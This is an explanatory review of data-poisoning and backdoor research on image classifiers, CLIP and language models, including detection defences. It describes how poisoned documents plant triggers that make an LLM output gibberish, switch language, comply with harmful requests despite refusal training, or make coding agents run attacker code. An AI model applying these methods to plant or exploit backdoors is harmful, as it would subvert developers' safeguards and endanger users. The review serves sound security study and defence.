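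The usual poison fraction doesn't apply to this attack, because the attacker never touches the original training set. Half the retraining images carry the trigger, but the attacker cannot freely choose what it looks like. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo activates many neurons slightly and none strongly, so training the model to respond to it disturbs the model's ordinary behaviour. They also tried skipping the substitute images and retraining the face model on outside photographs with a trigger. The trigger then worked on 99% of outside faces but on only 36% of faces from the original data.

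### A few mislabelled pictures

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who has no access to the model, knows neither the network nor the training data, and can only add a small number of images with labels of the attacker's choosing. They had in mind an insider who helps collect photographs for a company's face-recognition entry system and wants it to mistake an outsider for a senior employee.

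The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. A network trained from scratch on the clean images was 97.83% accurate. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target label with more than 85% confidence, as a security system might require.

The attack that needed the fewest poisoned images used one photograph of a face as the trigger. Chen and colleagues made five slightly noisy copies, labelled them as someone else and added them to the training set. In all ten repetitions, the network then gave the wrong name to the photograph and to every new noisy copy. Five images in 600,000 were enough, but the noise changed each pixel value by at most 5 on a scale of 255, so the network only had to memorise one picture.

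A backdoor that anyone can use needs a pattern that works on any face. Chen and colleagues blended the pattern $k$ into an image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, each pixel is 20% pattern and 80% face. The method is useful because the attacker can use a different $\alpha$ for training and for the attack. A faint pattern in training helps the poisoned images pass inspection, and a stronger one in the attack triggers the backdoor more reliably. With a Hello Kitty cartoon at 2% in training and 20% in the attack, 115 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 83.0%, and 577 gave 99.9%. A pattern of random coloured dots is harder for people to see, so the attacker can make it stronger. With the dots at 20% in training and 50% in the attack, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of 97.4%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 97% in these runs.

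Nobody can blend random dots into their own face at a door, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses. They pasted the glasses onto training faces at 20% strength and onto test faces at full strength. For medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%. Large black-framed reading glasses, which cover less of the face, managed only 7% with the same number, and the black frames needed about ten times as many images to match the sunglasses. (With real glasses on five volunteers, success varied from person to person.)

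These 57 images are only about 0.01% of the dataset, largely because it covers 1,283 people. Each person has about 470 images on average, so the poisoned images would make up roughly a ninth of an average target's pictures. Anyone who looked through those pictures would find dozens of photographs of other people in faint sunglasses.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition network whose feature-extracting layers had been trained on clean data, so that only the last layer learned from the poisoned images. The Hello Kitty trigger became much less efficient, needing 1,154 poisoned images for a 92.7% success rate. The random dots became easier to use, however, and 11 images gave a 99.86% success rate. Clean features evidently help only if they respond weakly to the trigger, and a user cannot know which trigger an attacker will pick.

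### Poison with correct labels

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced feature collision, an attack that works without any control over the labels. Feature collision is a form of targeted poisoning, so it needs no trigger.

The attacker starts with the target photograph $t$, say of a fish, and an ordinary base picture $b$ of a dog. The poisoned image $p$ is the solution to

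$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of values in the network's second-to-last layer for image $x$. The first term is the squared distance between these values for the poison and for the target, so minimising it gives the final layer similar inputs for both. The second is the squared pixel-by-pixel distance between the poison and the dog picture, so minimising it keeps the poison looking like the dog. The number $\beta$ balances the two terms and has to be small enough to bring the poison close to the target in the second-to-last layer, but large enough to hide the changes.

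The computation alternates between the two terms. One step changes the pixels to bring $f(x)$ closer to $f(t)$. The next moves the changed image part of the way back to the original, $b$, by taking a weighted average of the two. If the step size multiplied by $\beta$ is 0.25, for instance, the result is 80% changed image and 20% original.

Training on the poison, labelled "dog", then tends to put the fish on the dog side of the boundary too.

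Shafahi and colleagues first tested the case where the user trains only the last layer of a large network and keeps the rest frozen. They added one poisoned image to a training set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method had succeeded on 57% of targets in the same task.

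This is close to the best case for an attacker. The final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example perfectly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible. The attacker also had the exact network that the victim used to extract features, which is plausible only when the victim has downloaded a popular public model.

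The attack became much harder when training updated every layer. A single poisoned image failed because training changed the early layers until the network could again distinguish it from the target, which it had resembled in the original feature layer.

To keep the network from easily separating all the poisoned pictures from the target photograph, the researchers used 50 different base pictures and blended the target into each at 30% opacity before computing the poison. Training then moved the target into the base pictures' class along with the poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time in getting birds misclassified as dogs. For aeroplanes misclassified as frogs, it succeeded 53% of the time, or 70% if the attacker chose aeroplanes the network was already unsure about.

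Only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, but the victim's network was small, had an accuracy of 74.5%, and started from weights already trained on clean data. A faint image of a bird laid over a picture of a dog may also be easier to notice in a full-sized photograph than in a thumbnail.

### Attacks on networks the attacker has not seen

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model. But a poisoned image that is close to the target in one network's feature layer may be far from it in another's. The paper's attack therefore crafts the poisoned images against several networks at once, rescaling the distances so that none dominates, and surrounds the target with these images instead of aiming them all at the same point.

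Later work dropped the idea of collision and asked directly which changes to the training images would make the finished network misclassify the target. If $\Delta$ stands for the changes, $x_t$ for the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the wrong label the attacker wants, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(f_{\theta^{*}(\Delta)}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

where $\theta^{*}(\Delta)$ are the parameters that training produces from the altered data. An exact solution would mean training a new network to measure the effect of every small change. *MetaPoison*, by Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), uses an approximation. It looks only a few training steps ahead, and does so from several networks at different stages of training, so that the poison does not depend on one particular history. Most of its tests used CIFAR-10, but the victim's network could start from random weights, which the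 Poison Frogs attack had not attempted.

*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), found a cheaper approximation called gradient matching. A gradient gives the direction in which a training step will move the parameters. The attacker computes the direction that would teach the network the wrong label for the target, then adjusts the poisoned images until ordinary training on them pushes in nearly the same direction:

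$$\min_{\Delta}\; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_{\theta} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_t), y_{\text{adv}}\big),\; \sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\Delta_i), y_i\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. The labels $y_i$ of the poisoned images stay correct, and a limit on $\Delta_i$ keeps the changes hard to see. Each training step on these images also moves the victim's network slightly towards misclassifying the target, which never appears in the training set. The method takes little enough computation to use on all of ImageNet, where altering 0.1% of the images could cause a chosen misclassification in networks trained from scratch.

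Both papers also tested their attacks on Google's AutoML Vision, a commercial service that trains image classifiers on customers' data without disclosing how. *MetaPoison* reported the first successful poisoning of models trained this way. In *Witches' Brew*, the service trained five models on a poisoned ImageNet. All five ranked the attacker's label among their top five predictions for the target image, but only one ranked it first.

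These tests are good evidence that an attacker does not need to know how the victim trains. They are weaker evidence that the attack is reliable, since only one of five runs succeeded outright. The researchers also acted as the victim, uploading the poisoned data from their own accounts, so they did not have to get it past a data collector.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Correct labels can make a backdoor harder to plant. If the attacker puts a sticker on some correctly labelled pictures of dogs, the network can already recognise the dogs by their ears and fur. Associating the sticker with the label "dog" barely reduces the network's error, so it may not learn the association.

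*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), describes a way to plant a backdoor using correctly labelled training pictures. For example, the attacker adds a sticker to pictures of dogs and makes the dogs harder for the network to recognise. This can be done by adding a small adversarial change, of the kind that fools a trained classifier, or by using a generative model to blend each picture slightly with one from another class. A person still sees a dog, but the usual features now point less clearly to the right answer, so the network can reduce its error by using the sticker. At test time, the sticker makes the network answer "dog" for pictures of other things.

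In a comparison in *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this attack had to poison 0.40% of the training data to succeed more than 90% of the time. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 200 images, or 4% of the target class. The same comparison gives 7% for BadNets, so correct labels do not necessarily make an attack less efficient. The adversarial changes require extra computation, but they also make each poisoned image more effective.

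### Image-text models

Some newer image models learn from pictures paired with nearby text from the web instead of labels from a fixed list. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. To classify a picture, a user compares its list with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the caption with the closest match.

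*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes attacks on contrastive models trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned images. Three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, could make a model misclassify one chosen picture. A backdoor triggered by a small patch in the image required 300 pairs, or 0.01%.

Such fractions are far below the percentages common in experiments on CIFAR-10, but the number of poisoned images is less unusual. In a set of 600,000 faces, Chen and colleagues had needed five images to plant a backdoor triggered by one photograph, and 57 for one triggered by sunglasses. The larger change is that the labels are now web captions, which are often loose, incomplete or irrelevant. Developers accept them because checking millions would cost too much. A reviewer of a curated dataset can correct a wrong label, whereas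 an attacker's misleading caption has the same effect as a wrong label and is much less likely to be noticed.

### Recent attacks with very little poison

Feng and colleagues' attack is among the most efficient reported so far. It uses the blending formula of Chen and colleagues, but computes the pattern instead of using a cartoon or random dots. Using a substitute network, the attacker adjusts the pattern until blending it into pictures of any class produces nearly the same internal features. Because the pattern has to work equally well for all classes, the blended pictures gather in a small region between the classes, where clean pictures are rare. A few poisoned examples are then enough to determine which class the network assigns to that region. In Feng and colleagues' analysis, the share of the region not assigned to the attacker's chosen class shrinks exponentially as poisoned examples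 are added.

In one attack, researchers poisoned 0.01% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is five images. The attack success rate on three types of convolutional network was between 94% and 100%, whether or not the poisoned images had correct labels. The range was the same when the attacker's substitute network and data differed from the victim's. On transformers, a newer type of network, the success rate with such a mismatch was somewhat lower, with a minimum of 87%. The strongest rival method reached 39% on CIFAR-10 with the same amount of poison.

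It is less clear how much of this success is due to the poison. A pattern that moves images of every class into the same region of feature space already does much of what an evasion attack does, without any change to the training data. The five poisoned images teach the network to assign the target label to that region. The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to test the same pattern on a network trained without the poison and count how often it predicts the target label. If it often does, the attacker could succeed without poisoning the training data.

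Feng and colleagues say the attack reduces accuracy on clean images by less than 0.5%, which holds for most of their CIFAR-10 results. But on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, the convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points, which a developer with an unpoisoned network for comparison could well notice. Ten poisoned images seem too few to cause such a large drop, so part of it may come from differences in how the clean and poisoned networks were trained.

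Simple classifiers are vulnerable too. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which separates classes with flat boundaries) and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The training data were 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images were poisoned. Attack success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

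The same paper compared this with random label flipping. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy and the random forest lost less than one. But the forest's backdoor worked on every triggered MNIST image, even at a 5% poisoning rate. Random errors tend to cancel out when many trees vote, but the trigger always appears with the same class label, so every tree can learn it. Choosing the forest for its tolerance of bad labels would not have protected a developer from backdoors.

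For the two linear models, the researchers rescaled each pixel by how much it varies across the training set, a common practice that favours the attacker here. The corner is black in nearly all clean MNIST images, so it varies mainly because of the poison. If 20% of the training images have a white corner, rescaling places white 2 standard deviations above the pixel's average. If only 5% do, it places white 4.4 standard deviations above. A rarer trigger therefore gives the model a larger input value, which helps explain why poisoning 5% of the images worked about as well as poisoning 20%.

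### Comparing the results

The poison fractions in these papers are hard to compare because the attackers differ in what they know and in what they count as success.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Training images | Poisoned images | Poison fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, purple sunglasses | No knowledge of the model, free choice of labels | about 600,000 | 57 | 0.01% | over 90% |
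| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer only | The victim's feature extractor | 1,800 | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers | The victim's pre-trained network | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| *Empirical Evaluation*, white square | Free choice of labels | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 97–100% |
| Feng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | A substitute network and some images | 50,000 | 5 | 0.01% | 88–100% |

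In the row for Shafahi and colleagues, the success rate is the share of attacks that worked, with each attack aimed at one image. In the other rows, it is the share of images containing the trigger that fooled a model.

Results for the same attack can differ widely between papers. Feng and colleagues list 7% as the smallest poison fraction at which blended triggers succeed more than 90% of the time, but Chen and colleagues reached 97% success with 115 poisoned images in 600,000, or 0.02%. The two papers used different datasets, patterns, blending strengths and numbers of classes, any of which could account for part of the gap. Researchers have therefore rerun many of the attacks under common conditions, and some do much worse than in the original papers.

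The scale of the experiments has not grown steadily. *Witches' Brew* used full-sized ImageNet photographs in 2020, and Carlini and Terzis used 3 million captioned images in 2021, but both of the 2026 papers here use pictures between 28 and 64 pixels wide. With small images, researchers can train hundreds of networks with little computing power, which they need to do to estimate the success rate reliably. Small images also make it harder to judge whether a person would notice the poison, because a change that is invisible in a thumbnail may be obvious in a full-sized photograph.

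Researchers have firmly established that networks can learn a planted rule, which is the third of the six conditions for a real attack. Networks have done so with many kinds of trigger, with wrong or correct labels, and in several designs that the attacker never saw. But the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. In most of the tests they also added the trigger to the test images by computer, with the same colours and position as in training, and passed the images straight to the model. Only the Post-it note and the volunteers' glasses had to work through a camera.

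## Repeat tests with other data, training methods and scale

An attacker who can only supply data does not choose the victim's network, the training settings or how much clean data is mixed with the poison, so an attack that works only under the conditions of its original paper is of little use to them. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the published success of several attacks on image classifiers depends on those conditions.

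### Four attacks, one change at a time

The four attacks studied most closely all use poisoned images with correct labels. The two targeted attacks are feature collision and the "convex polytope" attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, which surrounds the target with poisoned images. The two backdoor attacks are the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Madry and the hidden-trigger attack, which alters ordinary images until their internal features match those of an image with a patch on it, so the patch never appears in the training data.

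Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created each original experiment on CIFAR-10 and then changed one condition at a time, usually with 100 trials per condition. Each trial used a randomly chosen target image and pair of classes, because some of the original papers tested only one fixed pair. The standard error is at most about five percentage points.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
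|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, re-created | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Data augmentation and standard optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Network type the attacker has not seen | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Network pre-trained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |

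Even the re-creations did not match the published figures exactly. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in the re-creation and roughly 60% of the time in the comparable test by Shafahi and colleagues.

Data augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images so that the network sees many versions of each. Developers use it because it improves accuracy. (In these experiments, ResNet-18 scored 95% with it and 87% without.) It also did most of the damage to the two targeted attacks. With augmentation and the original optimiser, Adam, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. Switching to stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for image networks, then lowered convex polytope to 12% but did not weaken feature collision. (For convex polytope, the paper's text gives 19% and its table 12%.)

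The choice of network mattered just as much. Feature collision's success rate fell to 4% on ResNet-18, a widely used design, because the attack had originally succeeded on a small variant of an older network. Convex polytope was unaffected by the switch to ResNet-18 only because its paper had already used that network, and its success rate dropped to 16% on an unfamiliar one.

Researchers limit pixel changes to test whether the poisoned pictures would get past a person. The original feature collision attack had no firm limit, and one of its poisoned cat pictures was unrecognisable. With a limit strict enough to keep the pictures looking natural, the attack succeeded 7% of the time. It did no better when researchers flipped the target photograph horizontally.

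Patch size also affected how well the backdoors worked. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell from 69% to 20% when the patch shrank from eight pixels across to three.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then kept the poison fraction at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. The success rate rose from 6% to 92% for the label-consistent backdoor, from 46% to 78% for feature collision and from 26% to 53% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, but fell from 100% to 26% for convex polytope. So a poison fraction does not describe an attacker's budget unless the dataset size is also given. The reason the attacks differed is less clear. A network trained from scratch on 500 images recognises very little, which may explain why the label-consistent backdoor reached only 6% at that size.

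### Why feature collision depends on frozen layers

The last layer computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the second-to-last layer's values, $f(x)$. For a class with weights $w$, the scores of a poisoned picture $p$ and the target $t$ can therefore differ by at most

$$|w^{\top}f(p) - w^{\top}f(t)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|$$

Feature collision makes the right-hand side small. If the victim freezes the earlier layers and trains only the last one, it stays small unless the weights become very large. A last layer that learns to classify $p$ as a dog will then nearly always classify $t$ as a dog too. If the victim also trains the earlier layers, $f$ changes and the features of the two pictures can move apart, as they did for Shafahi and colleagues. A victim who starts from random weights never uses the attacker's $f$.

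The features probably changed very little in the re-created experiment that produced the 92%, so it may not be a real counterexample, even though the victim trained every layer. The victim started from the attacker's exact network, which already classified 99.99% of its training images correctly, and trained it further only briefly at a low learning rate.

With 500 poisoned images in 50,000 and the same limit on pixel changes, feature collision succeeded 18% of the time when the victim froze layers that the attacker knew, but 1.3% of the time when the victim trained from scratch. Convex polytope and both backdoor attacks also succeeded less than 3% of the time when the victim trained from scratch.

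*Witches' Brew*, which matches gradients instead of features, did better. Its success rate against networks trained from scratch averaged 26%, with 45% on the type of network the attacker had used to craft the poison and 25% and 8% on two others. On TinyImageNet it reached 32%, and Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of the convex polytope attack, reached 44%. But the TinyImageNet figures come from only 25 trials each, and the victim had the same type of network as the attacker.

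An attacker can partly make up for not knowing the frozen layers by crafting the poison against several networks at once. With 250 poisoned images in a training set of 2,500, this raised feature collision's success on unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%. However, the poison all came from one class, which had only 250 images, so the attacker had to alter every picture in that class. To check how realistic such control is, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class.

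### Wider comparisons of backdoors

*BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), is a much larger common test, limited to backdoors. They ran 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings across four datasets, four networks and five poison fractions. They had found that researchers usually compared a new method with only a few earlier ones, on a few datasets, under threat models that did not match.

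A shared test like this is a better basis for ranking attacks than figures from separate papers, but it can't be used to estimate what share of published backdoors would work again in a repeat test. Wu and colleagues left out methods that have too many settings or give results too random to reproduce. That is reasonable for software that others will use, but it excludes the attacks most likely to fail a repeat test. At least seven of the 20 attacks also need control of the training process, which an attacker who can only change the data doesn't have.

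The BadNets attack, which uses a visible patch and a wrong label, is easy to reproduce, even on the simpler classifiers in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. That study used a single random seed, and its results show some noise. On Fashion-MNIST, one linear model lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped but only 6.0 points with 20%. Differences of that size mean little in this study, but noise cannot explain the near-perfect success of its backdoors.

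### Whether more clean data dilutes the poison

If an attack needs a fixed fraction of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount.

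The poison was 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random through the training text. Each began like an ordinary document, followed by a fixed string, the trigger, and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, this is

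$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability a model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

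| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

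With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong and appeared at a similar stage of training. This result is more favourable to the attacker than Seddik and Seddik's budget curve, which would require a trigger about twice as strong in the largest dataset.

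A larger model might learn more from each document, which could hide a dilution effect. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and on double the standard amount of text. The attack's strength again depended on the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

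Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, teaching a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when they were packed into a few training steps. They suggest that it needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly. In a related run, poisoning changed Pythia's scores on eight standard tests by at most one percentage point.

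### Poisoning during fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, on data that taught it to comply when the request contained a trigger phrase. The success rate changed little as they varied the amount of harmless data mixed with the poison from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused most harmful requests without the trigger, including those with a similar phrase in its place.

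They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these results, with $n$ the number of training examples and $m$ the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

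Solving the formula for $m$ at any fixed success rate shows that increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires only about five more poisoned examples. We should not take the formula too literally, because it puts the number needed for 80% success at 32 to 37, below what the researchers observed, and they warn that many other functions would fit the same range.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant only if the training settings stay the same. With 1,000 training examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests, but nobody outside OpenAI can explain the difference because the company does not publish how its service trains models.

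### The effect of later clean training

These results depend on the poison being spread through training. If it comes early, later clean data can weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tested only three mixtures, too few to determine what makes a backdoor last.

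Clean fine-tuning was more effective at removing the backdoor. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Backdoors have survived safety training in some tests but not in others.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures a different effect, in which poison shifts a model's preference between two named entities without a trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 18.6 percentage points. After ordinary training to follow instructions, 7.4 points remained, or about 40% of the effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Large models can therefore be as easy to poison as small ones but lose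 more of the effect in later training, at least for this kind of poison.

### What 250 documents can and cannot do

The experiments do not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial language model do whatever an attacker wants. The main experiments trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to learn and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training data themselves, so they did not test how many would survive a developer's filters. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they trained only the two smallest on more than the standard amount of text.

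A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that harder behaviours need far more poisoned data. The researchers trained agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's code. The model had 32 attempts at each prompt, and the prompt counted as a success if any attempt ran the command.

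With a poison fraction of 0.1%, success rose with model size:

| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the request | Trigger is a rare string in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. This supports the claim that size offers no protection, though it is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger models. But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither is precise, but both are far too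 low for a reliable attack.

Clean data does dilute poison that merely lowers a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative increase in a language model's perplexity on clean text follows an approximate power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison fraction and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it trains. With $m$ poisoned documents among $n$, the fraction is $m/n$. If $C$ and $a$ stayed the same as the dataset grew, an attacker would have to increase $m$ in proportion to $n$ to do the same damage. An availability attack on a very large dataset would therefore require a very large amount of poison, unlike a simple backdoor.

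### Why some poison is fragile and some is not

The fragility of targeted clean-label attacks and the success of attacks with only 250 documents can be explained by what the model has to learn. In a targeted attack, the target photograph does not appear in the training set. The poison affects how the model classifies it only through features or gradients that the attacker computed on another network, which the victim's network has to resemble closely. Clean pictures of the target's own class also push the model towards classifying the target correctly. A new network or a flipped photograph is often enough to make the attack fail.

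A distinctive trigger appears in both the poisoned examples and the later input, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the victim's internal features. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they rarely contradict the link between it and the attacker's chosen behavior. This probably also explains why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. If a model reads each document once, 250 poisoned documents give it 250 examples of that link, however large the rest of the dataset is. Additional clean text only adds more training between those examples, and the Pythia experiments suggest that such training erases a backdoor slowly.

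A trigger alone is not enough, however. The label-consistent backdoor has one, but it succeeded in 1% of the benchmark's trials with networks trained from scratch. The limit on pixel changes also applied to the trigger patch, so the patch was nearly invisible in the training images. Because those images were correctly labeled, the network could learn to classify them with little use of the patch. Attacks with correct labels can still work, as the computed pattern of Feng and colleagues did. The attacker needs a signal that the network readily learns, but a defender who examines the data or the model's internal features may be able to detect it.

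## Tests of methods that detect or remove backdoors

An ordinary accuracy test will not catch a well-made backdoor, so a developer needs other methods. They can search the training data for poisoned examples, search the finished model for a trigger, or try to remove any backdoor without first checking whether the model has one.

### Finding poison in the training data

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed one of the first methods for detecting poisoned images for developers who train their own networks on outside data. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and records the network's internal features for every training image. Poisoned images stand out more in these features than in raw pixels because the trained network has learned to rely on the trigger.

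The developer then takes one class at a time. Let $R(x_i)$ be the features of image $i$, $\bar{R}$ the average for the class, and $v$ the direction in which the features of that class vary most. Each image gets an outlier score:

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the class contains a group of poisoned images whose features are far from those of the other images, $v$ points roughly from one group to the other and the poisoned images score highest. The developer deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network from scratch.

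The developer has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and then removes 1.5 times that many from every class. If one class of CIFAR-10 contains 250 poisoned images and the developer guesses correctly, he or she removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

In most of Tran and colleagues' trials, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst of the main trials, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

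These attacks used visible triggers and wrong labels. Tran and colleagues also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mu$ are the average features of each group, $\sigma^2$ limits the variance within a group and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the averages must be 11 times $\sigma$ apart, and at 0.1% they must be 77 times $\sigma$ apart. The constant is loose, so the method may work below these distances, but the guarantee gets weaker as the attacker uses less poison. Five poisoned images, which were enough for Feng and colleagues' attack, are 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class.

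An attacker can also make poisoned images harder to detect by giving them features that hardly differ from those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signature method on such images. The defence was told which class to search. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defence flagged 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

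Activation clustering relies on a similar assumption. It splits the training examples in each class into two groups by their activations in the network's final layer and flags the smaller group as poisoned.

### Starting from a few confirmed examples

A more recent method, SAGE, uses a few images that somebody has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main tests by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, the developer has 22 of them, two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a list of features. For each unchecked image $i$, the method then estimates the probability of poison as a weighted average over the confirmed images:

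$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\kappa\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if confirmed image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' features, and $\kappa$ sets how much the closest matches count. The developer deletes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

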